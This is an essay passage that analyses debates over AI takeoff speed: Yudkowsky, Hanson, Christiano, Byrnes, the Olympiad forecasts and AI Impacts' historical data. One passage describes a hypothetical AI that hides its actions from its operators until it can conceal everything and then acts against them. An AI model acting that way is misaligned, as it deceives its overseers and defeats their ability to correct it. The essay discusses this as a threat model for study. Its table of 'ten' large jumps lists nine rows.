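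The formula's weakness is that intelligence has no agreed unit. Yudkowsky points out that a given chess program needs exponentially more computing power to gain rating points at a steady rate. The same progress therefore looks exponential when measured in computing power and linear when measured in rating. One participant in the forum discussion *Why AI may not foom* called it "horrifically bad" to use schematic differential equations as if they meant something.

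That criticism is too harsh, because the variable I is a proxy for something people do want to know about. The formula is useful for finding out what a forecaster believes, because anyone who predicts an explosion has to say whether effort will surge, difficulty will fall, or both. It doesn't provide the numbers, which more recent growth models try to estimate.

### What human evolution suggests about difficulty

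Yudkowsky looked to the history of the human brain for evidence of how hard it is to increase intelligence. He was arguing against a possibility he called the "intelligence fizzle", in which each further step in ability takes, say, ten times as much effort as the last. At that rate, a million units of effort would produce 6 units of improvement, because a million is ten to the sixth power. Putting those 6 units back into the research would raise the total effort to 1,000,006. That would add less than three millionths of a unit of improvement, so self-improvement would end after one round.

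He doesn't think the fossil record fits that pattern. Evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He concedes that this comparison is crude, but supports it with an argument about brain size.

The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. A mutation might let it do the same thinking with 19%. If extra thinking had little value, or extra neurons added little thinking, the brain should then shrink and the body should use the saved energy elsewhere. But the brains of human ancestors grew as they improved, and human brains are now about four times the size of chimpanzees'. Yudkowsky infers that better mental "software" made additional "hardware" more valuable.

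If selection for intelligence became much more intense, steady progress in brain evolution could hide a steep rise in difficulty. Yudkowsky answers with a result from population genetics, that a mutation which raises fitness by a small fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. A mutation with a 1% advantage has a 2% chance, while one with a 0.1% advantage has a 0.2% chance and takes ten times as long to spread. So if the benefit of each new mutation had fallen a great deal, the evolution of the brain would have almost stopped.

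He acknowledges that this answer is incomplete, because fitness and intelligence aren't the same thing. If everyone prefers the cleverest available mate, a tiny mental advantage can greatly increase reproductive success, but an AI doing research doesn't get that extra benefit.

Evolution pushed on the brain from outside with fairly constant force, as in the first column of the table. Yudkowsky then "folds in" the curve by considering a machine that improves itself, which replaces the constant force with its own growing ability. He thought such a machine would either get stuck or improve faster and faster, with only a narrow range in between where progress is steady. In his 2008 post *Hard Takeoff*, he argued that a soft takeoff would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, and that nobody could predict the trajectory mathematically because recursion would magnify every small irregularity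 in it.

A reader replied that these two statements are hard to reconcile, because someone who can't predict the trajectory shouldn't be able to say that a gradual one is unlikely. Yudkowsky could answer that when we don't know the trajectory, we should spread our probability over many possible curves, only a few of which are gradual. But whether only a few are gradual is what's in dispute. In Bostrom's formula, growth is slower than exponential whenever difficulty rises with intelligence at all, which covers a wide range of cases.

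The evolutionary evidence comes from one lineage and a sparse fossil record, and what was hard for evolution may be easy for engineers, or the reverse. It still gives some reason to doubt that progress becomes drastically harder just above the human level, but it helps very little in judging whether the rise would take a week or thirty years.

### Hardware waiting for better software

A second source of speed is computing hardware that already exists. Suppose researchers discover how to run a human-level AI on 1,000 chips at a time when the world's data centres hold ten million suitable ones. Those data centres could, in principle, run 10,000 copies on the first day. If the copies then made the software ten times more efficient, the same chips could run 100,000. Writers on takeoff call this surplus hardware an "overhang". The wiki entry *AI Takeoff* lists it, along with the gap between chimpanzees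 and humans, among Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a hard takeoff.

Yudkowsky thinks an AI could compete with humanity using far less computing power than the roughly 10²⁶ operations per second that comes from counting every synapse in seven billion brains. Most people aren't scientists, and few scientists work on problems that would matter to a self-improving AI. Each of those few spends years relearning what others already know, then shares results through speech and writing, which are slow. Yudkowsky suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to match the human thinking that remains after these deductions.

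Chess provides some evidence that software can make old hardware much more capable. The program Deep Rybka 3.0 was far stronger than Garry Kasparov while running at 2.8 billion operations per second. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat him in 1997, ran at 11.8 billion. The comparison is loose, because Deep Blue also had purpose-built chess chips, but much of the improvement clearly came from better programming.

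*Why AI may not foom* points out that a program that is already 25% efficient can double its efficiency only twice. Programmers usually make their biggest gains by choosing the right general method, and later adjustments bring less and less. The post adds that no procedure can find the most efficient program for every problem.

There is certainly a limit to how efficient a program can be, but the argument is incomplete without an estimate of how far below that limit the AI starts. A program with one millionth of the possible efficiency could double its efficiency almost twenty times. The AI also doesn't need a perfect program, only a much better one than it has.

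The overhang argument has a different problem, which is that it requires many chips to be unused when human-level AI arrives. If weaker AI is already profitable, companies will have filled most of the chips with it, and anyone running a new system will have to outbid or displace that work. The surplus would be largest if human-level AI came as a surprise, so the argument partly assumes the sudden arrival it might seem to explain.

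### Hanson's economy of small innovations

Hanson doubted that any single system would race ahead, even if AI could improve AI. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expected a process like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people invent and refine many things and each invention gives others something to build on. Gears, for example, led to steam engines, which led to railways.

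In Yudkowsky's summary of Hanson's view, which Hanson hadn't confirmed, an early AI would be one small contributor to an economy of seven billion people, and nearly all its improvements would come from the rest of that economy. If one AI does 1% of the world's AI research and then doubles its output, the field speeds up by 1%. As AIs became cheaper, they would do more of the work, and economic growth would gradually accelerate toward the very fast doublings Hanson expected.

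Yudkowsky's main reply was that past economic growth had not changed the human brain. Farmers, printers and computer engineers all produced great wealth, but none of them could spend it on larger brains, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. An AI could use its gains to improve its own equivalents of all three. So he thought exponential growth in the human economy was a poor guide to what would follow.

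Hanson and Yudkowsky had also disagreed about method. Their collected debate includes an exchange on this, "Abstraction, Not Analogy" and "Whence Your Abstractions?". Hanson wanted to reason from earlier changes in the economy's growth, such as the one farming brought. Yudkowsky thought it was too easy to choose whichever precedent one liked. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had picked the steady improvement of computer chips, and another writer had picked past beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which had come true.

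The most useful part of the dispute is whether improvements spread. Even if knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, the most advanced country need not keep pulling away from the rest, because its discoveries cross borders. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that China was growing faster than Australia, at about 8% a year compared with 3%, because it could easily adopt what others had already learned. Human ancestors did pull away from chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements never spread to the chimpanzee gene pool.

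AI projects could resemble either case. One project is more likely to pull far ahead if it has few competitors, if projects keep their research secret, and if their systems differ so much that an improvement to one is useless to another. Progress will be more even if many projects use similar designs and find it more profitable to sell an innovation than to keep it to themselves. Yudkowsky expected one project to pull ahead, partly because AI designs at the time were so varied. But he said that the rapid progress of open-source chess programs had moved him significantly towards taking Hanson's view seriously.

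Since then, the leading companies have come to build broadly similar neural networks, which makes it easier for them to use one another's ideas, but they now publish much less about how they make them.

Sharing also takes time. In Yudkowsky's deliberately absurd example, a simple trick produces superintelligence five seconds after someone finds it, and no rival will find the same trick in those five seconds. So Hanson's argument is good evidence against one project dominating a takeoff of moderate speed, but it can't by itself rule out a faster takeoff.

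A better algorithm can be copied from one AI to another but not installed in a human brain. Even if AIs share their improvements freely, humanity as a whole could therefore fall behind them, as chimpanzees fell behind humans.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's best-known argument for a jump compares humans with chimpanzees. A few hundred thousand generations separate their brains, and the human brain looks mostly like an enlarged chimpanzee brain, yet only humans have been to the Moon. If fairly small changes to a brain made that much difference, fairly small changes to an AI might do the same. An AI that seems about as impressive as a chimpanzee could be one modest revision away from changing the world. Unlike Good's argument, this one would help explain why human-level AI itself might appear suddenly.

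One objection is that nobody got to the Moon alone. People can talk and write, so knowledge accumulates across millions of minds and many centuries, while most of what a chimpanzee learns dies with it. A modest change in the brain may have had enormous effects by making this accumulation possible. In that case, the jump came from crossing a threshold that can't be crossed again.

Yudkowsky considers arguments on both sides without claiming to settle the matter. People may be only just over the threshold, since they can't copy a skill directly from one head to another and AIs might be able to. But the first step might still matter most. A thousand individuals who share 1% of what they learn could outdo a hundred million who share nothing, while a thousand who share everything might not outdo a hundred million who share 1%. On the other hand, the printing press only improved on writing, yet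 it seems to have had larger effects.

Christiano replies in *Takeoff speeds* that human progress looked sudden because evolution changed what it was selecting for. Chimpanzees and their ancestors survived by finding food, avoiding danger and competing within their groups, and their success didn't depend much on inventing technology or building up a culture. Evolution had therefore left easy improvements in technological and cultural ability untouched until it began to favour them. People have a much smaller advantage over chimpanzees at the things chimpanzees did evolve to do.

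An engineering firm would see the same effect if it spent twenty years making its engines quieter and then decided to make them more powerful. It would probably find large gains in power within a year or two, while a competitor that had been working on power all along wouldn't. AI developers are like the competitor, because they want useful systems, measure how useful each one is, and pay for every improvement they can find. Christiano therefore expects AI to improve more smoothly at the tasks people care about than brains did.

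I doubt that one species can settle the question, but Christiano's reply removes most of the argument's force. It explains the human jump without implying one for AI. It also assumes that developers are improving the right kind of system. If their methods can't produce general intelligence, years of careful work may have missed the important improvements, much as evolution did.

### Byrnes and the missing algorithm

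In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that large language models, which get most of their ability from imitating human text, will never become AGI, no matter how much computing power and engineering companies add. He expects a different kind of algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain, to go from unimpressive to superintelligent within two years at most, and possibly almost at once. Good also saw a connection between his machine and the brain, and thought that designing it would require a better understanding of the brain, human thought, or both.

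Byrnes began by pointing out that people start companies, invent sciences and build rockets with nobody outside humanity to correct them. When he wrote in 2025, no AI could plan a business, start it and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. He doubted that more training would close the gap.

The human brain proves that some algorithm can do these things, and Byrnes argues that the algorithm must be fairly simple. People have only about 25,000 genes, which must also specify the rest of the body. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of roughly 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less one general-purpose learning system. With this same design, people learned to farm, write software and reach the Moon, though evolution had not prepared them for any of these.

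He estimates, from his views on how the brain computes, that training the new kind of AI would take a thousandth of the computing power used to train language models in 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4, from that period, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so by his estimate the new kind would take about 2 × 10²². Tens of thousands of groups worldwide could afford that.

Such a system would take off suddenly because of how it would learn. A language model gets useful abilities early by imitating what people have written, and Byrnes thinks it then struggles to go much further. A brain-like system has to work things out for itself. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to get a program of that kind to the level of a skilled player, but very little more to make it far better than any human.

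For a long time, the new approach would look worse than language models and attract little money or attention. By the time it could do valuable work that language models couldn't, its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. Byrnes thinks a training run might last a couple of weeks, and he doesn't rule out a single run taking a system from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence.

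In terms of Bostrom's formula, Byrnes expects difficulty to be low throughout this stretch, so progress would be fast even if human researchers did all the work. AI 2027 describes similarly fast progress, but it assumes that improvements become much harder to find and that automated researchers increase the effort faster than the difficulty rises. Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky that a superhuman AI could improve itself, but thinks the dangerous transition would already be over by then.

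#### Why hasn't someone found it?

The usual objection to a sudden takeoff is that a much better kind of AI would be so profitable that somebody would have discovered it already. Byrnes admits that very profitable technologies seldom stay undiscovered until a sudden breakthrough. But he names a few inventions that could have come years earlier, such as wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. He adds nuclear chain reactions with some hesitation, because they first required advances in physics.

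He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that carried a million-dollar prize and still had no proof when he wrote. The eventual proof might be long and intricate, or it might look simple afterwards. His main answer is the brain. Researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars without working out how to reproduce its learning algorithm, but that algorithm exists, so their failure so far can't show that there is nothing to find.

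This is a reasonable answer to the objection as stated, since a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time. But an invention like the wheeled suitcase doesn't give anyone control of the world, and none of the examples shows that a learning algorithm would go straight from useless to superhuman. Someone will probably find part of the idea before anyone has all of it. If the partial version does anything valuable, investors will notice and competitors will copy it, and progress will become visible well before superintelligence.

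Byrnes replies by asking what would hold the partial version back. For takeoff to be gradual, some obstacle would have to keep a system that can already do impressive things below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. Speed, number of copies and network size all seem too easy to increase to be that obstacle, and he can't think of anything else that would take so long. Thousands of small obstacles might have the same effect as one large one, but that would conflict with his belief in a simple core.

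Nobody has built the system, and engineers often discover what limits a machine only when they try to make it work, so Byrnes's failure to think of a bottleneck is weak evidence that none exists. The number of genes limits how long the brain's instructions can be, but researchers might still be unable to recover those instructions quickly or get by with a rough copy.

Language models might instead discover the better algorithm themselves. The change would then be a late stage in the gradual automation of AI research. Byrnes doubts this will happen, because he expects the models to remain research tools. He also says it would hardly matter to him, since the period after the discovery would be just as dangerous whether it came from people or models.

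His forecast depends on language models falling short. By early 2026 he had stopped saying that they would "plateau", because they were obviously still getting better at many things, and he acknowledged that he would probably have been surprised by how capable they had become. He still expected them to struggle with problems far from anything in their training data. If they overcome that too, a brain-like algorithm could still be possible, but it would arrive in a world that language models had already transformed.

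## Why did Paul Christiano and others expect weaker AI to change the world first?

Byrnes expects the decisive kind of AI to look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes dangerous. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano instead expects weaker AI to change the world first. He thinks that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build one that does the same things slightly less well, and that this AI will have changed the world a great deal by the time the more powerful one arrives.

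His argument has two premises. The first is that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody builds it earlier. The second is that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military power. If both are true, world economic growth should spend some time around 30% a year on its way from 3% to 3,000%.

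The first premise is close to a truism if any gap counts, but Christiano needs a gap of months or years, because a weaker AI that arrives an hour before the powerful one changes nothing. He expects investors to create that gap. Suppose a company can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been profitable for someone to raise $5 billion for an AI that could merely transform the world, because they would have earned enormous profits in those six months. By the same reasoning, someone might have spent $2.5 billion on a weaker system six months before that. Military rivals have a similar incentive. A country that spent less money sooner could gain a large advantage and use it to seize the company's work before the company finished.

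On this account, progress is smooth because many people look for profitable improvements and make each one as soon as it pays. Progress should be smoothest where the most money is at stake.

Yudkowsky took more than three years to reply in detail. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a short post that accompanied the essay, Christiano said that many people in AI safety strongly disagreed with him and that he didn't feel he really understood their view. A comment in the forum discussion *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds* said that Yudkowsky and his colleagues still disagreed with Christiano, but that they had other work to do and their views had many parts to write up. On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section, and he and Christiano then argued about it online until after midnight. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021)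 published the transcript in November.

In that transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagree even about the essay's opening claim, that a slower takeoff means a larger impact sooner. The claim assumes that superintelligence arrives on the same date either way, and Yudkowsky objected that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later too. For example, one forecaster might predict an abrupt takeoff in 2030, while another predicts that AI will start reshaping the economy in 2035 and reach superintelligence in 2040. The second forecaster expects more warning but a later impact. Christiano's claim is about how change is distributed before superintelligence, not how far away any of it is.

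### Does nearly the same technology have nearly the same effect?

Yudkowsky mainly disputed the second premise. He granted that a powerful AI will, in hindsight, have predecessors that resemble it, but he doubted that they would have had a comparable effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these weren't aircraft that flew 80% slower. Nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, added little to existing AI techniques in his view, yet it played far better than the trend in Go programs would have suggested.

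He also described a case in which an ability improves smoothly but behaviour changes suddenly. An AI that wants to act against its operators does nothing while it can hide only 95% of what it is doing, because the other 5% would give it away. It acts once it is very sure that it can hide everything. Tests of its skill at concealment would show only a small improvement, but the operators would go from no trouble to a catastrophe.

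Christiano replied that his claim was about what earlier systems could do, and that he had no strong view about how much of the final system's technology would exist earlier. He argued that if the final system can go from ordinary to overwhelming in a day, a system built years before could have done the same in a month, and would have got there first. He also put the claim in terms of money, saying that he is surprised when a research project produces something worth far more than it cost, but not when a project disappoints.

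Christiano thought that AlphaGo had a simple explanation. Individual programmers had set the standard in computer Go, so when a large laboratory took up the problem, it found improvements that nobody had yet paid for. A few days later, in a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he suggested that Yudkowsky was still overestimating the size of the jump. He asked whether neural networks would even show up as a noticeable jump on a graph of chess programs' strength over time.

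This explanation fits AlphaGo, and a field receiving vast investment should have fewer such gaps. But it doesn't cover the AI that hides its intentions, because there the jump comes from when the AI chooses to act, not from anything investors overlooked. Christiano could be wrong about that case and still be right about growth, since the economy might accelerate for years before any AI saw an opportunity to act.

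### The routes to a sudden jump

Besides the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, Christiano considered several ways in which a fast takeoff might happen.

Christiano expected people to see AGI coming and to invest heavily in it. If it instead emerged as a by-product of other work, nobody would have invested in it directly, and the first person to try might find large gains. Yudkowsky agreed that AGI wouldn't be an accident, but he expected a deliberate research project to have a prototype much more advanced than anything on sale.

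AI might also be missing some essential insight, the "secret sauce", and improve enormously once someone finds it. Christiano thought this was historically uncommon and that AI applications had depended relatively little on single insights. He asked believers in fast takeoff for their best examples. Yudkowsky offered nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' wind tunnel and the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models. He added AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins so well that it shocked researchers in the field. Christiano answered that transformers had helped significantly but weren't a huge jump compared with the gains from building larger models, though he admitted he had only one good graph in mind.

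A third route to fast takeoff involves what Christiano called universality, the ability to keep learning without a fixed limit, given enough time. An AI just below this threshold would get stuck, while one just above it could keep improving. Christiano replied that if universality is so valuable, developers will accept a slow and expensive version as soon as they can get one, so the first universal AI will be weak. In 2018, he suspected that people could already build one but hadn't bothered because it would be too slow to be worth using.

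Yudkowsky found it plausible that the first universal system would be weaker than a human, but his strongest reply to the essay was that this doesn't show it would stay weak for long. Its developers might be excited enough by the result to use a hundred times more computing power. The system might also have talents that early humans lacked, such as writing computer code or learning Go in a day. The slow takeoff that Christiano predicted requires AI to become general enough to double the world economy in four years, without anyone turning it, or anything else, into something far more powerful during that time.

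Christiano said he didn't yet understand a related argument, that an AI's understanding of the world might suddenly "click". Yudkowsky's version again relied on human evolution, since brains that evolved for chipping handaxes could also build spaceships. He thought something a little like this had happened between GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early language models, when many abilities seemed to appear together.

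Christiano was also not worried that a single model may go from hopeless to impressive within days during training. He was interested in how much better the finished model would be than the one somebody else had trained six months before.

#### Self-improvement and the last human

Christiano answered the argument from recursive self-improvement by saying that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky returned to his nuclear reactor analogy and said that this ignored the threshold at which a chain reaction sustains itself. Over 10,000 generations, a reaction in which each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 new ones shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its size, while one with an average of 1.001 grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky expected the mediocre stage to last perhaps a month, or possibly an hour.

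Christiano answered that AI research differs from a reactor because people are already improving AI. At first, AI adds only a little to their progress. Its contribution overtakes theirs when the two are about equally fast, and at that point AI should still take something like a year to become twice as useful. AI would somehow have to skip all the slower speeds to overtake people only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds.

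Christiano gave an example in which AI doubles the speed of AI research, then doubles it again after six months, and again after another three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, all the later doublings would fit into a single year. So even in his gradual scenario, there might be only about a year between the first doubling and an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky questioned whether anyone could measure the pace of AI research, and asked what would go on the vertical axis of such a graph. Christiano proposed tracking how much computing power a given task requires as methods improve, or how good the results are for a fixed amount of spending. Yudkowsky said the computing power measure would be "a cool thing to measure" but not obviously relevant to anything important.

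The last route is full automation. If people still do 5% of the work in a research project, the project can't run more than 20 times faster, however fast its machines are. Full automation removes that limit. Christiano expected this jump to be small, because by the time people left the process they would be making modest improvements to its output rather than holding it up. A firm losing a lot of time to its human staff would already have replaced them with slightly worse machines. Yudkowsky said this had little to do with his own view and was a poor description of how machines displaced people in Go.

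### Would investors find every step?

The case for gradual takeoff relies heavily on investors, and Yudkowsky thought Christiano gave them too much credit. Yudkowsky borrowed an idea from the investor Peter Thiel, who argues that innovation depends on "secrets", discoverable facts that few people know. For Christiano's argument to work, there can't be any such secret about the path to AGI. Many companies have to know which path is right and how profitable it is, and follow it as soon as it pays. Otherwise one project could spend $1 billion on the right approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it.

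Yudkowsky thinks the world seldom works so well. If investors were that good at spotting opportunities, they would have had vaccine factories ready before Covid-19. The Wright brothers spent almost nothing compared with everyone else trying to improve transport, and the first atomic bomb came from one narrow area of military research. Likewise, an industry could spend a trillion dollars on AI and the dangerous system could still come from "a weird prototype off to one side".

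Christiano thought the amount of money going into AI would make this unlikely. In 2021 he estimated that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected trillions before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. At that level of spending, the leading projects would already have found the easy improvements. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, because the money would arrive too quickly for competitors to try everything.

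They also discussed how long a company can keep a lead. Yudkowsky asked why Nvidia, which makes the chips most AI developers use, could sell them for ten times their cost, by Christiano's estimate. Christiano expected competition to shrink this margin, and he had moved his own investments from Nvidia to other chip companies. He admitted that the bet had lost over the previous year, when Nvidia rose 70% and the others 50%, and that he had been wrong to expect Google to compete harder. Nvidia's dominance in the years since also counts against his prediction, though one company's lead in chips is far from a decisive strategic advantage.

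Yudkowsky conceded that AGI might come from a widely pursued and profitable approach, but he objected to treating this as the default and expected disaster even in that case. The evidence since 2021 favors Christiano on this point, because the most capable systems have come from the approach that attracted the most money. Byrnes predicts that this will eventually stop being true.

### Could regulation keep weaker AI from mattering?

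Even if companies build every intermediate version, the economy won't change until other people use them. Yudkowsky thought laws and slow-moving institutions would mostly prevent that use. He pointed out that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, but then spend years getting permission to sell it. He also argued that if a city makes it illegal to build houses, AI won't be allowed to build them either. Flawless machine translation, in his view, wouldn't let in more foreign workers, because borders are closed to them for reasons other than language.

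Yudkowsky concluded that the economy now rewards only inventions clever enough to get around the rules. E-gold, an early digital currency, ran into legal trouble and failed, while Bitcoin got around the rules and succeeded. He thought a company close to building a world-ending AI might be able to use the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but that the AI would end the world a few years before regulators approved the car. He therefore expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

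Christiano's essay allows for delays in deployment. It says that current AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be quick to deploy, so there should be AI in between that takes an intermediate length of time. In the debate, he said that somebody would surely be allowed to make factories, robots, solar panels, mining equipment, power lines and computers. Some governments might refuse, but he found it improbable that all of them would. He also thought that AI could earn a few hundred billion dollars a year just from money that companies already spend on technology research.

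Regulation is a stronger objection to the forecast about world output than to the forecast about AI research. A laboratory needs no licence to let AI write its code or run its experiments, so research could speed up while hospitals and building sites carried on as before. Yudkowsky would then be right about growth, but weaker AI would still have had large effects before the strongest AI arrived, as Christiano expected, at least inside the laboratories.

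Christiano conceded that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then changed their minds. All the improvements they had put off would come at once. By this logic, a rule that keeps weaker AI out of use while its abilities go on improving makes the eventual takeoff more abrupt.

### What odds did they give?

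Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff, under his output-doubling definition, at about 30%. That figure includes the more extreme world that Yudkowsky imagines, which Christiano gave perhaps a 10–20% chance.

When a forum commenter asked whether this was overconfident, Christiano replied that he gave similar odds to several other strange futures: one with no great acceleration, one where growth takes off although AI has automated only a moderate share of mental work, and one where a single power halts economic growth before it gets very fast. He didn't see how he could raise his estimate for every unusual possibility at once.

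Yudkowsky gave no percentage for fast takeoff in the transcript, but called it "massively overdetermined" that the economy wouldn't double over four years before AI transformed everything. He and Christiano had trouble turning this into a bet, because Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky agreed that such growth would favour Christiano if it was clearly due to AI.

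They also compared forecasts for Codex, OpenAI's early coding model. Christiano guessed that it would earn less than $10 million a year at first and then double its income annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky couldn't claim credit for predicting an outcome when his view allowed for so many. That is a fair complaint about scoring, but someone who thinks the future is hard to predict should consider a wide range of outcomes plausible.

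### The Mathematical Olympiad forecasts

In November 2021 they finally found a disagreement that would be settled within a few years. They forecast whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual competition for secondary-school students with three problems on each of two days.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from February 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those contests. The hardest problem normally meant problem 6, but he would use problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) and problem 6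 was algebra.

The full terms are on Manifold's prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had the same four and a half hours a day as the students. It could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check, but only fully correct answers counted. It had to settle on one answer to each problem, so its makers couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best. They also had to choose the system and have the software and computers ready before they saw the problems.

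Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano meant an AI built before that July's contest, but this confusion about the deadline didn't matter in the end. Traders on Manifold gave gold a 45% chance a few days before the 2025 contest, and that month both OpenAI and Google announced gold-medal results. The market resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation. Each company's system solved the first five problems but missed the sixth, a combinatorics problem, so these results didn't meet the conditions of Christiano's 4% forecast.

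Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had. Christiano called this one "bit" of credit, meaning a factor of two. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much, if nothing else were relevant. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, since he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. One commenter thought a factor of two was far too much for a question neither man had spent much time on, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to update much less.

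#### What the result says about takeoff

Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit the speed of AI progress more than steadily scaling up models does. Together with his 8% forecast, these figures imply that he thought gold was about 13% likely if a hard takeoff was coming and about 6% likely if it wasn't. He said the change would be smaller if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. He also expected to raise his probability that AI would transform the world by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, but that is a separate question from takeoff speed.

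He had also listed reasons why the result wouldn't settle much. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so rapid gains there were compatible with his belief that progress is smooth in crowded fields. There was hardly any past trend to extrapolate. Competition mathematics isn't economically important, so the result couldn't show whether investors would invest heavily in useful AI. And he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar theorem-proving methods.

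Shortly before the 2025 Olympiad, Christiano wrote on Manifold that progress in mathematics had been close to the 90th percentile of his expectations. He had thought that if an AI did win gold, it would probably be a more traditional theorem-proving program, in a year when enough of the problems suited a machine. He had considered it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard, unusual problems in combinatorics. He attributed part of his error to a habit of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field, and he had competed in the Olympiad himself.

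So the result is decent evidence that Christiano underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, but weak evidence for a fast takeoff. The gold medals also followed earlier progress. In July 2024, a year before them, DeepMind had announced that its AI had reached a silver-medal standard.

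## Does the history of technology favour gradual change?

Christiano's argument from competition applies to technology in general, so past technologies are a test of it. If he is right, sudden jumps should be rare, and rarest where people care most about the result. Gradualists tend to start from the impression that technology usually improves gradually, and they ask anyone who predicts a jump in AI to explain why AI would be different.

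AI Impacts spent several years testing that impression. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how its researchers looked for sudden jumps in technological progress. They collected around ninety suggestions from friends, readers, online questions and a bounty, and also searched for images of graphs with abrupt turns. They kept the cases for which they could find historical data on some natural measure, such as pounds of cotton cleaned per person per day.

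For each new record, AI Impacts researchers decided whether earlier progress had been linear or exponential, and how fast it had been. They measured a jump as the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years it actually took. Suppose a machine's output is 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year, and five years later a new design reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only 5, so this is a 95-year jump. AI Impacts called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years, and "robust" if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

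Explosives are the most extreme example of a sudden jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) measures an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of it. This figure rose from around 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, doubling about every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, reached about 4,500. That is roughly eleven more doublings, or some 5,600 years of progress at the old rate. With slightly different data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at around 7,000 years of progress, and at over 3,000 years on the other trends the group tried.

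The jump disappears if one measures explosive power per dollar instead. In 2014 dollars, an early plutonium bomb cost about $16,800 to make per ton of TNT equivalent, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. Including development costs raises the bomb's figure to $111,000 per ton. These figures are rough, and the one for TNT leaves out the other parts of a conventional bomb, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons improved explosive power per dollar.

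In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano calls the arguments for a nuclear discontinuity much stronger than those for any other technology, but he thinks physics explains the discontinuity. Nuclear energy is far denser than chemical energy, with nothing in between, and nobody can make a cheaper bomb by settling for a weak chain reaction. His argument for smooth progress depends on somebody being able to build a slightly worse version earlier, which wasn't possible here. He also estimated that nuclear bombing cost about as much as firebombing during the war and became ten times cheaper only by 1950. One commenter replied that generals measure bombing by targets destroyed rather than tons of TNT, and that a single bomber could now do what had previously taken a whole campaign.

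### The ten large jumps

AI Impacts found ten events that produced large, robust jumps.

| Event | What improved | Size of the jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | About 2,100 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | About 1,300 |
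| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | About 350 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per unit of mass | About 7,000 |
| The Paris Gun (First World War) | Altitude of a man-made object | About 230 |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
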